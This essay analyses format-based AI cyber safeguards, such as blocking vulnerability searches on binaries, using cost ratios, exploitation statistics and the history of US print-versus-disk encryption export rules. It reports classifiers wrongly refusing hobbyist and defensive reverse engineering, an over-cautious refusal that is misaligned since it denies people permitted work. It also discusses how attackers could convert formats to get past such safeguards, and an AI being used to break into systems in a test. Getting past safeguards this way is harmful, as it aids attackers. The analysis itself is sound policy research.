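*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark, measures how often AI models comply with risky cyber requests and how often they refuse legitimate defensive ones. These rates don't determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one misuse.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrongful block costs a professional $200 of working time. One misuse in a thousand leads to an attack that costs $10 million, and the rest do no harm. The average misuse then costs $10,000, or 50 times as much as a wrongful block. Rare disasters can therefore justify a rule that is wrong about most of the people it stops. But the result depends on which misusers convert. The ratio of 50 is above the break-even of 33 that applies when half of the misusers convert and all misuse is equally harmful, but far below the break-even of 165 that applies when the misusers who convert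 are the dangerous ones.

The $200 may also be much too low, because a wrongful block can lead to an attack if it stops the router's owner from finding and reporting a serious flaw. The manufacturer can still search its own source code, but it is unlikely to do so if it has stopped supporting the product.

When the rule falls back to an older model, legitimate users lose only part of what they wanted, and misusers keep part of the help. If the weaker answer removes 30% of the value to legitimate users and 30% of the harm from misuse, the break-even stays at 16.5. If it removes 30% of the value but 60% of the harm, the break-even falls to 8.25. This could happen if legitimate users mostly ask about flaws that are easy to find, while the dangerous ones are hard to find. If it removes 60% of the value but only 30% of the harm, the break-even rises to 33.

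A company also has to compare the format rule with a block on both formats. In the original example, extending the block to source code would stop 40 more malicious requests and 8,910 more legitimate ones. That is worthwhile only if a misuse is more than about 223 times as harmful as a wrongful block. The format rule is the best of the three policies when this ratio is between 16.5 and 223. Below that range the company should allow both formats, and above it the company should block both. Fable 5 blocked much of the searching in both formats, and Anthropic's move to a more selective rule in Opus 5 makes sense if the real ratio lies in a range like this.

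If misusers convert their binaries to source code, the range narrows from both ends, because more of the misuse arrives as source code. If half of the misusers with binaries convert them, the range runs from 33 to about 127. If five-sixths do, and legitimate users do not, binaries are no more suspicious than source code and the range disappears.

### Two tests for a format rule

Telling a binary from source code is usually easy, and weighing the two harms against each other is partly a matter of judgment for whoever writes the rule. The remaining premises are factual claims, and each can be tested.

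The first test of a rule that restricts a format is whether format tracks risk. The rule passes if, before anyone has adapted to it, misusers bring the restricted format substantially more often than legitimate users do. The second test is whether the rule still works when people convert one format into another. It passes if the difference between misusers and legitimate users remains large after people have adapted, especially among the misusers who could do the most damage.

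A rule can pass one test and fail the other. A ban on programs written in Fortran, an old programming language, would be tedious to get around, but attackers have no particular preference for Fortran. A ban on messages that contain the word "exploit" might catch many attackers on its first day but hardly any a week later, once they had learned to avoid the word.

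## Whether attackers and defenders use different formats

A rule against searching binaries passes the first test only if attackers bring binaries substantially more often than defenders do. Anthropic did not measure this when it tested how often Opus 5 blocks searches for vulnerabilities. It sorted the conversations by format and called the source-code group "defensive vulnerability discovery", assuming that format correlates with intent. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from surveys of reverse engineers and records of attacks.

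### Insiders and outsiders

The case for the correlation is based on access to source code. Companies that write programs and maintainers of open-source projects have the source code and good reason to search it for flaws. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives two examples. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which it then fixed, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested the model on its own live code.

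People who have the source code seldom choose to work from the binary, because it takes much longer. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) cites an experiment in which people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about malware from decompiled fragments of under 150 lines. So somebody who searches a binary for flaws probably lacks the source code, and therefore probably didn't write the program.

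Attackers who target closed products are usually in this position. They often target network edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN gateways, which connect a company's network to the internet and generally ship with compiled software. According to MalwareTips' *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* (2026), attackers have copies of this software and run fully automated analysis on it.

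But this shows only that format separates insiders from outsiders. It separates attackers from defenders only if few outsiders are defenders and few attackers can get source code, and both are doubtful.

### Defenders who have only the binary

With malware, the correlation is reversed. The criminal who wrote the ransomware has its source code, while the victim has a compiled file. Criminals sometimes take apart each other's tools, but most people who examine a malware binary are probably trying to stop it.

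Malware was also the most common answer when Barone, Baggili and colleagues asked people what they had reverse engineered, in *A Reverse Engineering Education Needs Analysis Survey* (2022). The 93 respondents, mainly security professionals, teachers and students, gave 176 answers, of which 40 were desktop applications. Many reverse engineered malware for an incident response team or to teach others. In their spare time, most liked to enter capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems.

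The survey reached few people who would admit to being criminals, so it cannot show what share of all work on binaries is legitimate. It does show that the legitimate group is varied. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent survey of how 153 practitioners use language models in reverse engineering, has the same limitation. In presenting the study, Basque and colleagues list vulnerability discovery among the aims of people who secure compiled software, along with identifying malware and reconstructing programs. Defenders therefore do vulnerability discovery, the task that Opus 5 blocks, on binaries.

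Defenders need to scan software without its source code because organizations depend on software they bought. Stokel-Walker quotes Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, who wants banks to scan their own systems with the best AI available. A bank has no source code for many of the products it uses, so a model that searches only source code could scan only part of the bank's systems.

Even a software company may lack the source code for parts of its own product. Black Duck's *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026) describes audits of commercial software, many of them done before one company bought another. The auditors found 84% of the open-source components automatically from developers' component lists. Finding the other 16% took closer work, including analyzing compiled parts that came without source code. Black Duck doesn't report how many of the 16% were compiled parts.

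Other people work on binaries because the maker has stopped supporting a product, or because they want it to work with something else. A factory may need to repair a control program whose supplier and source code are both gone. Someone with an unusual computer may want to write a driver (the software that lets a computer operate a device) for a printer that doesn't support that computer. Both begin as an attacker would, by decompiling the program and working out what it does, though neither is necessarily looking for vulnerabilities.

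### Attackers who can read the source code

Attackers can read open-source code as easily as its maintainers can, and almost all software contains it. Black Duck found open-source components in 98% of the 947 commercial codebases it audited between November 2024 and October 2025, with an average of 1,180 components per application. The 98% figure counts a codebase with one open-source component the same as one built almost entirely from them. Synopsys' *2024 OSSRA report* (2024), an earlier edition of the Black Duck report, has a better measure of volume. It found that 77% of the code and files its auditors scanned in 2023 came from open source.

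The companies in these audits are not a random sample, and the share in firmware could be quite different. Still, a product sold only as a binary may consist largely of code that anyone can download. A thief who recognizes an open-source library inside the router's firmware can download the library's source code and ask Opus 5 to search it. The request looks the same as one from a volunteer helping the library's maintainers.

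Flaws in such code can be extremely dangerous. React2Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2025, affected React, an open-source framework used to build websites. Black Duck explains that an attacker could run code on a vulnerable server without a password by sending one specially written web request.

Attackers can also use a published repair to find further flaws. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, Claude found nothing significant by feeding the program large numbers of random inputs and then analyzing the code. It then read the project's history of changes, noticed an earlier security repair, and looked for other places that called the same function. One of them lacked the repair, and Claude built a file that crashed the program. Carlini and colleagues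 reported their discoveries to the maintainers, but an attacker could have used the same method.

For closed products, attackers learn from patches by patch diffing, which compares the binaries from before and after the patch. Attackers who follow patches therefore work with whichever format the manufacturer or project publishes. An attacker who steals a company's source code can also search it as an insider would. There are no published figures on how often attackers do this.

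Anthropic's tests of attacking ability also rely on source code. In ExploitGym, which contains 869 real vulnerabilities, the model receives the vulnerable source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to turn them into a working exploit. This shows that researchers consider source code a realistic starting point for an attack, but it doesn't show what real attackers prefer.

### What attackers exploit

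Records of attacks offer a rough check. *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, lists 884 vulnerabilities for which evidence of an attack first appeared in 2025. VulnCheck sorts them by type of product, not by license, so the right-hand column below is inferred from how such products are usually distributed.

| Kind of product | Vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in 2025 | What an outsider can usually get |
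|---|---|---|
| Network edge devices | 191 | Binary |
| Content management systems, mostly WordPress | 163 | Source code |
| Open-source software | 129 | Source code |
| Server software | 104 | Either |
| Operating systems | 66 | Either |

Content management systems, such as WordPress, are programs for running websites. Web servers run WordPress and its add-ons from source code, so anyone who installs them can read the code.

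The two source-code rows add up to 292 vulnerabilities, or 33% of the total, and edge devices make up 22%. The remaining 45% could be in either format, so between 33% and 78% of the exploited vulnerabilities were in software whose source code an attacker could read. The categories are somewhat mixed, since a few content management systems are closed-source and edge devices contain open-source components. But even 33% is too high to treat source code as the defenders' format.

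The proportion may have risen since. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports that content management systems accounted for a third of 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Attackers have also used flaws that AI found in open-source products such as Linux and commercial ones such as Windows. *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (2020), which predates the current AI models, similarly cites Ransbotham's finding that attackers targeted open-source software more often than closed software.

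These counts depend heavily on who is looking for exploited flaws. Garrity notes that the number of exploited WordPress add-ons grew at about the time several WordPress security companies began cataloging more of the add-ons' flaws. The US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities is much shorter and may miss more open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive's *The silent majority of exploits* (2025) publicizes an analysis by the security company Miggo, which found that 88% of open-source vulnerabilities with working exploits were missing from that list. But the list is meant for flaws that attackers have used, and some working exploits exist only because researchers wrote them, so the 88% figure overstates how many attacks the government missed.

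A bigger problem with using any of these lists to judge a format rule is that they record which flaws attackers used, while the rule concerns how people find flaws. For about 71% of VulnCheck's 2025 vulnerabilities, the earliest evidence of an attack came after the flaw was public. Some of those attackers may have known about the flaw beforehand, but many could have worked from the public description without searching any code. The lists also count a flaw in an obscure WordPress add-on the same as one in a firewall that protects a bank. If attacks through edge devices do much more damage, binaries matter more than their 22% share suggests.

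### Reverse Engineer Anything

In the fall of 2026, many people who were neither attackers nor security professionals started working on binaries. They used Reverse Engineer Anything, a free tool that connects reverse engineering software to AI coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, Koebler (2026) describes people who replaced the operating systems on their televisions, turned baby monitors into AI assistants and revived devices that manufacturers had abandoned. Mehta (2026) reports in *Fed up with ads and bloatware on your smart TV?* that hundreds of owners were using AI to remove advertisements from their televisions, and warns that they could break the televisions or leave them with new security holes.

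By early November, users of both companies' agents were running into restrictions. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* that the two companies handled these restrictions differently. At Anthropic, flagged requests to Fable or Opus 5.5 fell back to Opus 4.8 as usual, and Claude Code then stayed on that model until the user switched back. In its documentation, Anthropic calls this expected routing for security work and tells users that it does not count against their account.

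Some of these fallbacks were mistakes even by Anthropic's standards. One user wanted to analyze a network driver for a 3D printer they owned, and another was taking apart an old video game. Neither task required a search for vulnerabilities. A locked television is a harder case, because the owner may need to find a security flaw to install different software on it. A classifier that blocks this search applies the policy correctly, even though the owner harms nobody. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't rule out security research on systems users own, but Cornelißen points out that the classifier has access only to the task.

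OpenAI's restrictions had more serious consequences. Koebler reports that the company banned a developer who had used Codex to reverse engineer Samsung televisions, citing its rules on "cyber abuse". The developer insisted that the work was purely local and had tripped the safeguards of Daybreak, OpenAI's program for cyber access. Others received warnings or lost some access after asking Codex to reverse engineer hardware or their own code.

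On October 26, Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and came from "difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. Cornelißen found no official statement or policy change by November 11, although OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that legitimate work could trigger a safeguard.

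If Gogineni is right, OpenAI's system was acting somewhat like a format rule that nobody intended. Examples of attacks used to train a classifier will include a lot of decompiled code, so the classifier could easily come to treat such code as a warning sign in itself. Koebler's less charitable explanation is that large AI companies are protecting other large companies from their customers. The restrictions do suit television manufacturers, but nothing in the reports shows that this was the motive, and misfiring classifiers explain the restrictions at least as well.

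The episode weakens the case for treating binaries as suspicious, because a new tool brought in many legitimate users within weeks. The likelihood ratio falls as binaries make up a larger share of legitimate requests. How far it fell is unknown, since the reports come from people who complained in public and neither company has released figures.

Koebler also found that some users were moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards. If hobbyists leave Claude and Codex while attackers keep trying, attackers will make up a larger share of the remaining requests about binaries, and the rule itself will have made the assumption behind it look correct. If attackers leave first, their share will shrink and the assumption will look wrong.

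### Blocked security teams

Security professionals had been complaining since the summer. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, describes models that refuse to untangle disguised malware or explain a working exploit. The analyst has to do the work by hand, which takes time that a team responding to an attack doesn't have.

Bianco's main example is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI models broke into during a test in July 2026. Hugging Face's usual AI model refused to help investigate, so the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco argues that most organizations couldn't have switched at short notice, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

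This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but weak evidence about binaries. Bianco doesn't say what Hugging Face submitted, and investigating a break-in involves logs and scripts as well as compiled files. A company could drop its format rule and still refuse such a request because it mentions stolen passwords or exploits.

Anthropic has acknowledged this drawback. Carlini and colleagues warned in February that blocking in real time would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". The company defends the wide safety margin by saying it allowed the release of Fable 5 to everybody. If the alternative is a model that only a few chosen organizations can use, a malware analyst who sometimes gets an answer from Opus 4.8 is still better off than one with no access to Fable 5.

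Bianco accepts that this was a fair trade when the leading models were far ahead of the alternatives, but thinks open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. That makes the margin harder to defend, because attackers lose less when a company blocks them and defenders gain less by putting up with the blocks. The argument for the margin is still strong wherever the restricted models are clearly better. But it only justifies having a wide margin somewhere, and Anthropic still needs separate evidence that binaries are the right place.

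### How strong the correlation is

Access to source code correlates most strongly with defensive use when the code is unpublished. A person who has a company's private source code is usually an employee or contractor, so searching it for flaws is probably defensive unless somebody stole the code. The correlation hardly exists for open-source code, since both sides read the same files. It reverses in malware analysis, because defenders usually have only the binary while the attackers who wrote the malware have the source. The contested case is the search for flaws in somebody else's closed-source product, where attackers, independent researchers and worried customers all start from the binary. No published study has measured how many of each there are.

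As a rough calculation for a general coding assistant, suppose attackers search each format in proportion to its share of VulnCheck's list. Binaries would then make up between 22% and 67% of their searches, depending on how many of the unclear cases involve binaries. The binary share for legitimate users is unknown, so the table uses two invented values.

| Binaries as a share of legitimate searches | Likelihood ratio if 22% of attackers' searches are of binaries | Likelihood ratio if 67% are |
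|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 3.4 |

The lower share is plausible for a product like Claude Code, mainly because most of its users write software and have their own source code to check. Anthropic's claim is therefore probably true of its users as a whole, but it could be true even if attackers don't prefer binaries. Among security professionals, who routinely handle binaries, the ratio could be close to 1.

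Anthropic could replace much of this guesswork with data it already collects. It sorted vulnerability searches by format, and it used a language model to judge which conversations in a separate sample of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 traffic were purely defensive. Judging the vulnerability searches in each format the same way would give a direct estimate of the likelihood ratio. The sample should come from models that didn't yet have the rule, before users had a reason to adapt. The language model would also have to ignore format when judging purpose, or the estimate would assume the link between format and purpose that it was meant to test.

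A good cover story can still fool a grader, so the company should also look at accounts whose purpose it learned another way. It could compare the formats used by accounts later linked to real attacks with those used by professionals it has verified. Neither group is typical, because careful attackers escape detection and many honest users never apply for verification. A large difference between the groups would still support the rule, and a small one would be strong evidence against it. The comparison should also record how much damage each attack did, in case the worst attackers favor one format. OpenAI could help by publishing how many accounts it restored after restricting them for reverse engineering.

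## Printed text and electronic code in encryption export control

In the 1990s the US government let people export encryption source code on paper but not on a disk. Opponents of this rule turned thousands of printed pages back into electronic files and recorded how long the work took. Their records are a rare measurement of the effort needed to convert an artifact from a permitted format into a restricted one.

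### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption exports much as it controlled weapons exports. The Arms Export Control Act allows the president to list "defense articles" that need an export license. In the 1990s this list, called the US Munitions List, covered tanks, body armor and radar, and its Category XIII(b) covered cryptographic devices and software that could keep information secret.

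The regulations treated encryption software differently from "technical data", which meant know-how, such as instructions for building or repairing a weapon. Anyone could export technical data that was already public. When an exporter claimed this exemption for encryption source code, the US State Department (1994) replied that cryptographic software did not count as technical data. Publishing the code therefore did not exempt it from export controls as long as the department regarded it as software.

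The government was concerned about losing access to foreign communications. William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts them, told a court in 1995 that the spread of cryptographic products would help foreign intelligence targets hide information. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), senior intelligence officials accepted that strong encryption would eventually spread and that they would be able to read less as it did, but they wanted controls to delay this. A rule that restricts electronic code but not printed text can serve this modest goal even if anyone can convert print to electronic form, provided that converting it takes long enough.

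Anthropic restricts binaries because it thinks attackers are more likely to submit them. The export rule did not depend on a similar assumption about who wanted electronic code. A foreign bank and a foreign spy agency would both prefer the disk to the book, so their choice of format would not distinguish them. The rule could work only because converting printed code to electronic form took effort.

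### Karn's book and disk

Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* explains how encryption methods work and prints source code for several of them in Part Five. In February 1994 Philip Karn, a software engineer, asked the State Department whether the book needed an export license. According to Richey's opinion in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction, but said this did not apply to the disks readers could order from Schneier.

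Karn then asked about a disk that contained only the source code printed in Part Five. The department classified it as a defense article. At first its staff pointed out that the disk held each listing in a separate file and so was not an exact copy of the book. Karn appealed twice, and the final decision from the US State Department (1995) kept the disk under control on the broader ground that it "can function to encrypt communications", whatever information it might also contain. A user could compile the files "with little effort".

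This reasoning has a gap, because source code cannot encrypt anything until someone compiles it, whether it is on a disk or in a book. Neither the disk nor the book is functional if "function" means that the code works as it stands, and both are if it means that someone can turn the code into a working program. The only difference is how much effort the conversion takes, so Karn measured that effort.

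Karn took the 18 pages that contained Triple DES, which applies the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the US government's standard cipher, three times with three keys. Karn, in *Declaration of Philip R. Karn, Jr*, gives the time for each step:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Photocopying the pages | 5 minutes |
| Scanning them, including about an hour to learn the equipment | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Correcting the text until it compiled | 50 minutes |
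| Writing a short test program | Under 5 minutes |
| Finding the errors that the test revealed | About 1 hour |
| Total | 3 hours 30 minutes |

Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts a picture of a page into text, made many mistakes, such as reading the digit 0 as the letter O. Karn corrected the visible ones, and compiler errors revealed more, but the program still gave wrong results. After about an hour, he found the last error, a number misprinted in a table in the book. The correct number appeared in an earlier chapter.

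The skill this required matters as much as the hours. Somebody who could scan but not program might have stopped at a version that compiled but encrypted messages incorrectly. But nearly a third of the time went on learning to use a scanner, which Karn would not have to do again for the next cipher. The code could also be typed instead of scanned. *Declaration of Barbara Tuthill* (1995) reports that two legal secretaries typed the same pages, without the programmers' comments, in a combined 2.77 hours. Karn estimated that typing and correcting the code would take less than five hours.

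Karn also argued that the disk posed no danger. Some of its ciphers were useless for keeping secrets, including the Enigma cipher, which the Allies broke in the Second World War. Much of the rest was already on foreign internet sites.

Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in March 1996. Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items belonged on the munitions list, so Richey considered only Karn's constitutional claims, including the claim that treating the disk and the book differently was arbitrary. The Constitution required only a reasonable fit between the government's purpose and its method, and the different treatment met that standard because Karn had conceded that using the book took more time and effort. Richey declined to examine whether the code's availability abroad made the control pointless, since this would mean second-guessing the president's foreign policy.

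The ruling therefore provides little support for the rule as policy. Richey accepted that converting printed code to electronic form took effort, but he did not consider whether it took enough to stop anybody. An afternoon's work would have done little to deter a foreign intelligence service that wanted DES.

### The move to the Commerce Department

In November 1996 President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. New regulations followed on December 30, administered by the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS). They kept the distinction between print and disk and the reason for it, which is still in the regulations. According to BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, the government controls encryption software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information" rather than anything a reader might learn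 from it.

An appeals court sent Karn's case back to the lower court because of the change. Karn applied to the Commerce Department, which classified the disk as 5D002, the control list's code for encryption software. In August 1997, Karn told a mailing list that the disk still needed a license (*updated web pages in my case*).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that was suing over the controls, thought the government exempted paper because officials were afraid of losing in court. The effort of typing in printed code may therefore not have been the main reason. In *Scanning the Source Code*, a chapter of its 1998 book *Cracking DES*, the EFF argued that judges might not understand floppy disks but would recognize a ban on books as censorship. It added that the 1996 regulations explicitly exempted paper but reserved the possibility of controlling it later.

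An earlier dispute over a book supports this explanation. In January 1995, MIT Press asked the State Department about a book containing the source code of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a popular program for encrypting email. In *Declaration of Robert V. Prior*, Prior, the book's editor, recalled telephoning every week or two for an answer. In June, MIT Press gave up waiting and shipped the book to Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan. That same day, an official told Prior informally that the NSA wanted to control it. The State Department never replied, and the book sold out two printings.

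The NSA's reported view is second-hand, because the official would not put it in writing. If the report is accurate, the agency that best understood the danger did not think printing PGP on paper made it safe to export. The government may have chosen not to restrict the book because a ban would have been awkward, and then justified treating print differently by citing the effort of converting it to electronic form.

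### Six thousand pages of PGP

Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, intended readers to turn the 1995 book into electronic code. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) told them they could scan it with OCR software and predicted that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library or bookstore. By September, a mathematician at the University of Bremen was trying to rebuild PGP from the book (Hortmann, 1995, *new source of PGP sourcecode*). At the time, Zimmermann was under criminal investigation because earlier versions of the program had spread abroad over the internet. The government dropped the case in 1996.

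A much bigger conversion followed in 1997, after Zimmermann's company published the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes. Activists led by Ståle Schumacher bought a set in mid-June and took it to Norway. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that the American electronic version had by then turned up on a server in the Netherlands, presumably through an illegal export. Anyone willing to break the law could therefore get the program without any conversion, but the activists wanted a copy that people outside the United States could use legally.

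The books had more than 6,000 pages. Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008) puts the effort at more than 70 people and over 1,000 hours. The volunteers finished at a hackers' camp near Amsterdam. Eudes (1997), in *The "cypherpunks" liberate PGP*, describes a small group completing the job at four in the morning on August 11. The source code went onto the University of Oslo's website the same day. PC Week's *Encryption detour discovered* (1997) pointed out that exporting the same software on a disk would have been illegal.

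Most of the effort went into proofreading. Antonomasia (1997), one of the volunteers, explained in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* that the OCR software seemed to expect ordinary language and so changed unfamiliar abbreviations, such as "cfb" to "cib". Nobody could tell from the printed page how many spaces followed a tab. The programmers' comments, which do nothing when the program runs, took up perhaps 30% of the proofreading. For part of the weekend the volunteers had to work without the printed pages because somebody had mislaid them.

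Five months later, Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University and Schumacher converted PGP 5.5 from print to electronic code over the Christmas holidays. They spent roughly 100 hours scanning the books and correcting 5,000 pages. Nijssen's explanation appears in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998). A sheet feeder let the scanner run all day with little attention. The publisher had chosen clearer fonts, printed visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces, and supplied a program that repaired common scanning errors. The table compares this conversion with the earlier ones.

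| Conversion | Pages | Hours of work | Minutes per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple DES, scanned and corrected by Karn | 18 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Triple DES, typed without comments or corrections | 18 | 2.77 | 9 |
| PGP 5.0, summer 1997 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| PGP 5.5, winter 1997–98 | 5,000 | 100 | 1.2 |

The figures for PGP are rough. If Nijssen meant 100 hours for each person, the last figure doubles to 2.4 minutes per page, still about a quarter of the time each page took in the summer.

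Only the sheet feeder was an improvement in general technology. The other reductions in effort came from the publisher, which wanted foreigners to have the code. The government had relied on the difficulty of converting print to electronic code, but its opponents could reduce that difficulty, and the regulations did not stop anyone from designing a book to be scanned. A format rule is especially weak when the supplier of the permitted format wants the recipient to convert it.

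One of the worst parts of PGP 5.0 to recover from print had been `BINARIES.ZIP`, a compressed file that the publisher had also printed. A single wrong character can ruin a compressed file, and a proofreader can't use the meaning of the text to find it. For version 5.5, Nijssen and Schumacher rescanned every page that contained an error. This reduced the number of bad pages from 217 to 30 and then to 6, which they corrected by hand. Recovering the whole file from paper took eight hours.

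Only one group had to do the conversion, so the work per user was tiny. If 100,000 people then downloaded PGP 5.0, the 1,000 hours came to 36 seconds per person. The delay was more significant. About eight weeks passed between the purchase of the books and the release of the code, though for PGP 5.5 the scanning and correction took less than two weeks. The export rule was meant to cause delay, but it gained the government a couple of months at most, and only against people who obeyed the law.

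### Books designed for scanners

The EFF used the same method to publish the designs of its DES Cracker, a machine that broke DES by trying every possible key. It would have preferred to put *Cracking DES* on the web, but at the time this counted as exporting the code, so it printed the listings with PGP's tools instead.

Those tools add a checksum to each line and each page. A checksum is a short number calculated from the text, so if the OCR software misreads a character, the number calculated from the scan does not match the printed one. The reader then knows which line to check instead of comparing every character.

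The reader still needs a program to do the checking, so the EFF's book includes two. The first is fairly simple and fits on one page, which the reader scans and corrects by hand. This is the only page that requires careful proofreading without help. The reader then runs the program on its own scanned page, and it opens a text editor at each line that fails its checksum. Once that page is clean, the program helps to correct a second, more capable one, which the reader uses for the rest of the book.

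The EFF also planned to link to any foreign electronic copies it learned of. The Commerce Department had stated that linking to encryption software hosted abroad was not an export. So once someone had scanned the book abroad, an American organization could direct readers anywhere to the electronic version without breaking the rules.

### What the rules have allowed since 2000

In January 2000 the government largely stopped trying to keep published encryption source code from leaving the country in electronic form. The new rule (Federal Register, 2000) was partly a response to open-source software. It added § 740.13(e), which let people export published encryption source code without a license if they charged no fee for commercial use and sent the government the code's internet address or a copy of it.

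The exception let a programmer post source code for anyone to compile, but not necessarily the compiled program. An October amendment in the Federal Register (2000) extended it to binaries compiled from eligible source code. In Karn's case, the State Department had cited the ease of compiling source code as a reason to control it, but that same ease made controlling the binary pointless once the source code could be posted freely.

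An item exported under a license exception is still subject to the regulations, so the exporter has to meet their conditions. Later changes removed published encryption code from the regulations altogether. BIS did this for certain free binaries in *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011). In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), it moved the provision on source code to § 742.15(b), which now applies even if the author charges a royalty for commercial products based on the code.

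Since March 2021, most people who publish encryption source code have not had to notify anyone. Notification is still required only for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognized standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. The table summarizes the current rules.

| What someone sends abroad | Treatment under the Commerce regulations |
|---|---|
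| A printed book of encryption source code | Outside the regulations |
| Published electronic source code with standard cryptography | Outside the regulations, with no notice |
| Published electronic source code with non-standard cryptography | Outside the regulations if the publisher emails a notice |
| A published binary whose source code qualifies | Outside the regulations |
| A published binary whose source code is secret | Controlled, unless BIS's rules class it as a mass-market product |
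| Unpublished electronic source code | Controlled, though a license exception often applies |

The regulations are worded less neatly than the table suggests. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition (eCFR), keeps published encryption software under control, except for certain binaries. Read alone, it would also control published source code, which § 742.15(b) expressly releases. The more specific provision on source code must prevail, because otherwise the exception for binaries would depend on source code that was still controlled.

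The distinction between paper and disk also survives. A BIS note to § 734.3 exempts "a printed book or other printed material" but not source code in electronic form, such as on a floppy disk or CD-ROM. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001) used nearly the same words. The distinction now matters mainly for unpublished code. A company that emails such code to a contractor abroad needs a license or a license exception. Under the note's wording, a printout of the code would be exempt, although BIS also controls some encryption know-how separately.

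Export rules for published code now depend on its availability rather than its format. The same binary is free of controls if its source code is public and may be controlled if it isn't. Anthropic's policy for Opus 5 has no such exemption. Its safeguards block a search for flaws in the binary of an open-source program, even though anyone can download the source code and ask about that instead. Exempting binaries with published source code would reduce security very little, since an attacker can already submit the source code. However, it would be hard to check that a binary really came from the source code its user names. An exporter has to know this about its own product, while a classifier would have to compile the source code and compare the results, which may differ slightly even when the claim is true.

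BIS still uses some format rules. Since 2020, § 734.7(c) has kept control of certain files for making guns if someone posts them online in an electronic format that is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The examples are G-code, which lists the machine's movements, and AMF, which describes an object's shape. Software still has to turn an AMF file into movements for a particular printer, so BIS evidently considers a file ready even if an automatic step remains. This is much like the State Department's view of Karn's disk, but the line is easier to defend here because it separates making a gun from designing one. Someone who downloads a ready file needs a machine and material, while someone with only a written description also needs the skill to design the gun.

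### Limits on key length

The government also restricted encryption by its strength. A key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many possible keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Each additional bit doubles the total, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. A machine that needed nine days to try every 56-bit key could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

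From 1992, US companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. For RSA, a method that browsers used to exchange keys, the usual export limit was 512 bits. RSA keys have to be longer because an attacker can break one by finding the two prime numbers multiplied to make it, which is much faster than trying every key.

A limit on key length, like a format rule, depends on a property of the artifact and not on the user. It is not a format rule in the narrow sense, since a 40-bit program and a 128-bit program can both be binaries. It matches the government's concern much more closely than the distinction between paper and disk did, because key length largely determines whether an intelligence agency can read a message. It is also harder to evade by conversion, because scanning the source code of a 40-bit program produces another 40-bit program. Somebody has to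 rewrite the encryption to make it stronger.

The limits probably delayed strong encryption more than the ban on disks did, because they affected the products that most people used. Sameer Parekh, who ran an encryption company, recalled in a post quoted by Financial Cryptography that most American companies chose to "sell broken products to their overseas customers". Parekh's company hired programmers abroad instead. The volunteers who scanned PGP helped only people who wanted strong encryption enough to install it, not those who used whatever came with a web browser.

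A numerical limit goes out of date as computers improve. In 1996, the National Research Council recommended that the government gradually relax but not abolish its controls, and make products with 56-bit DES easy to export. Two years later, the EFF's machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The January 2000 rule released mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits after a review. In June 2002, companies could for the first time export mass-market products above 64 bits to most countries without a license, following a 30-day review (Federal Register, 2002).

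### FREAK and Logjam

Support for weak encryption outlasted the export limits. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the server agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, developers included weak "export-grade" methods so that American servers could communicate with exported browsers. Many servers still accepted these methods in 2015, although no browser had needed them for years.

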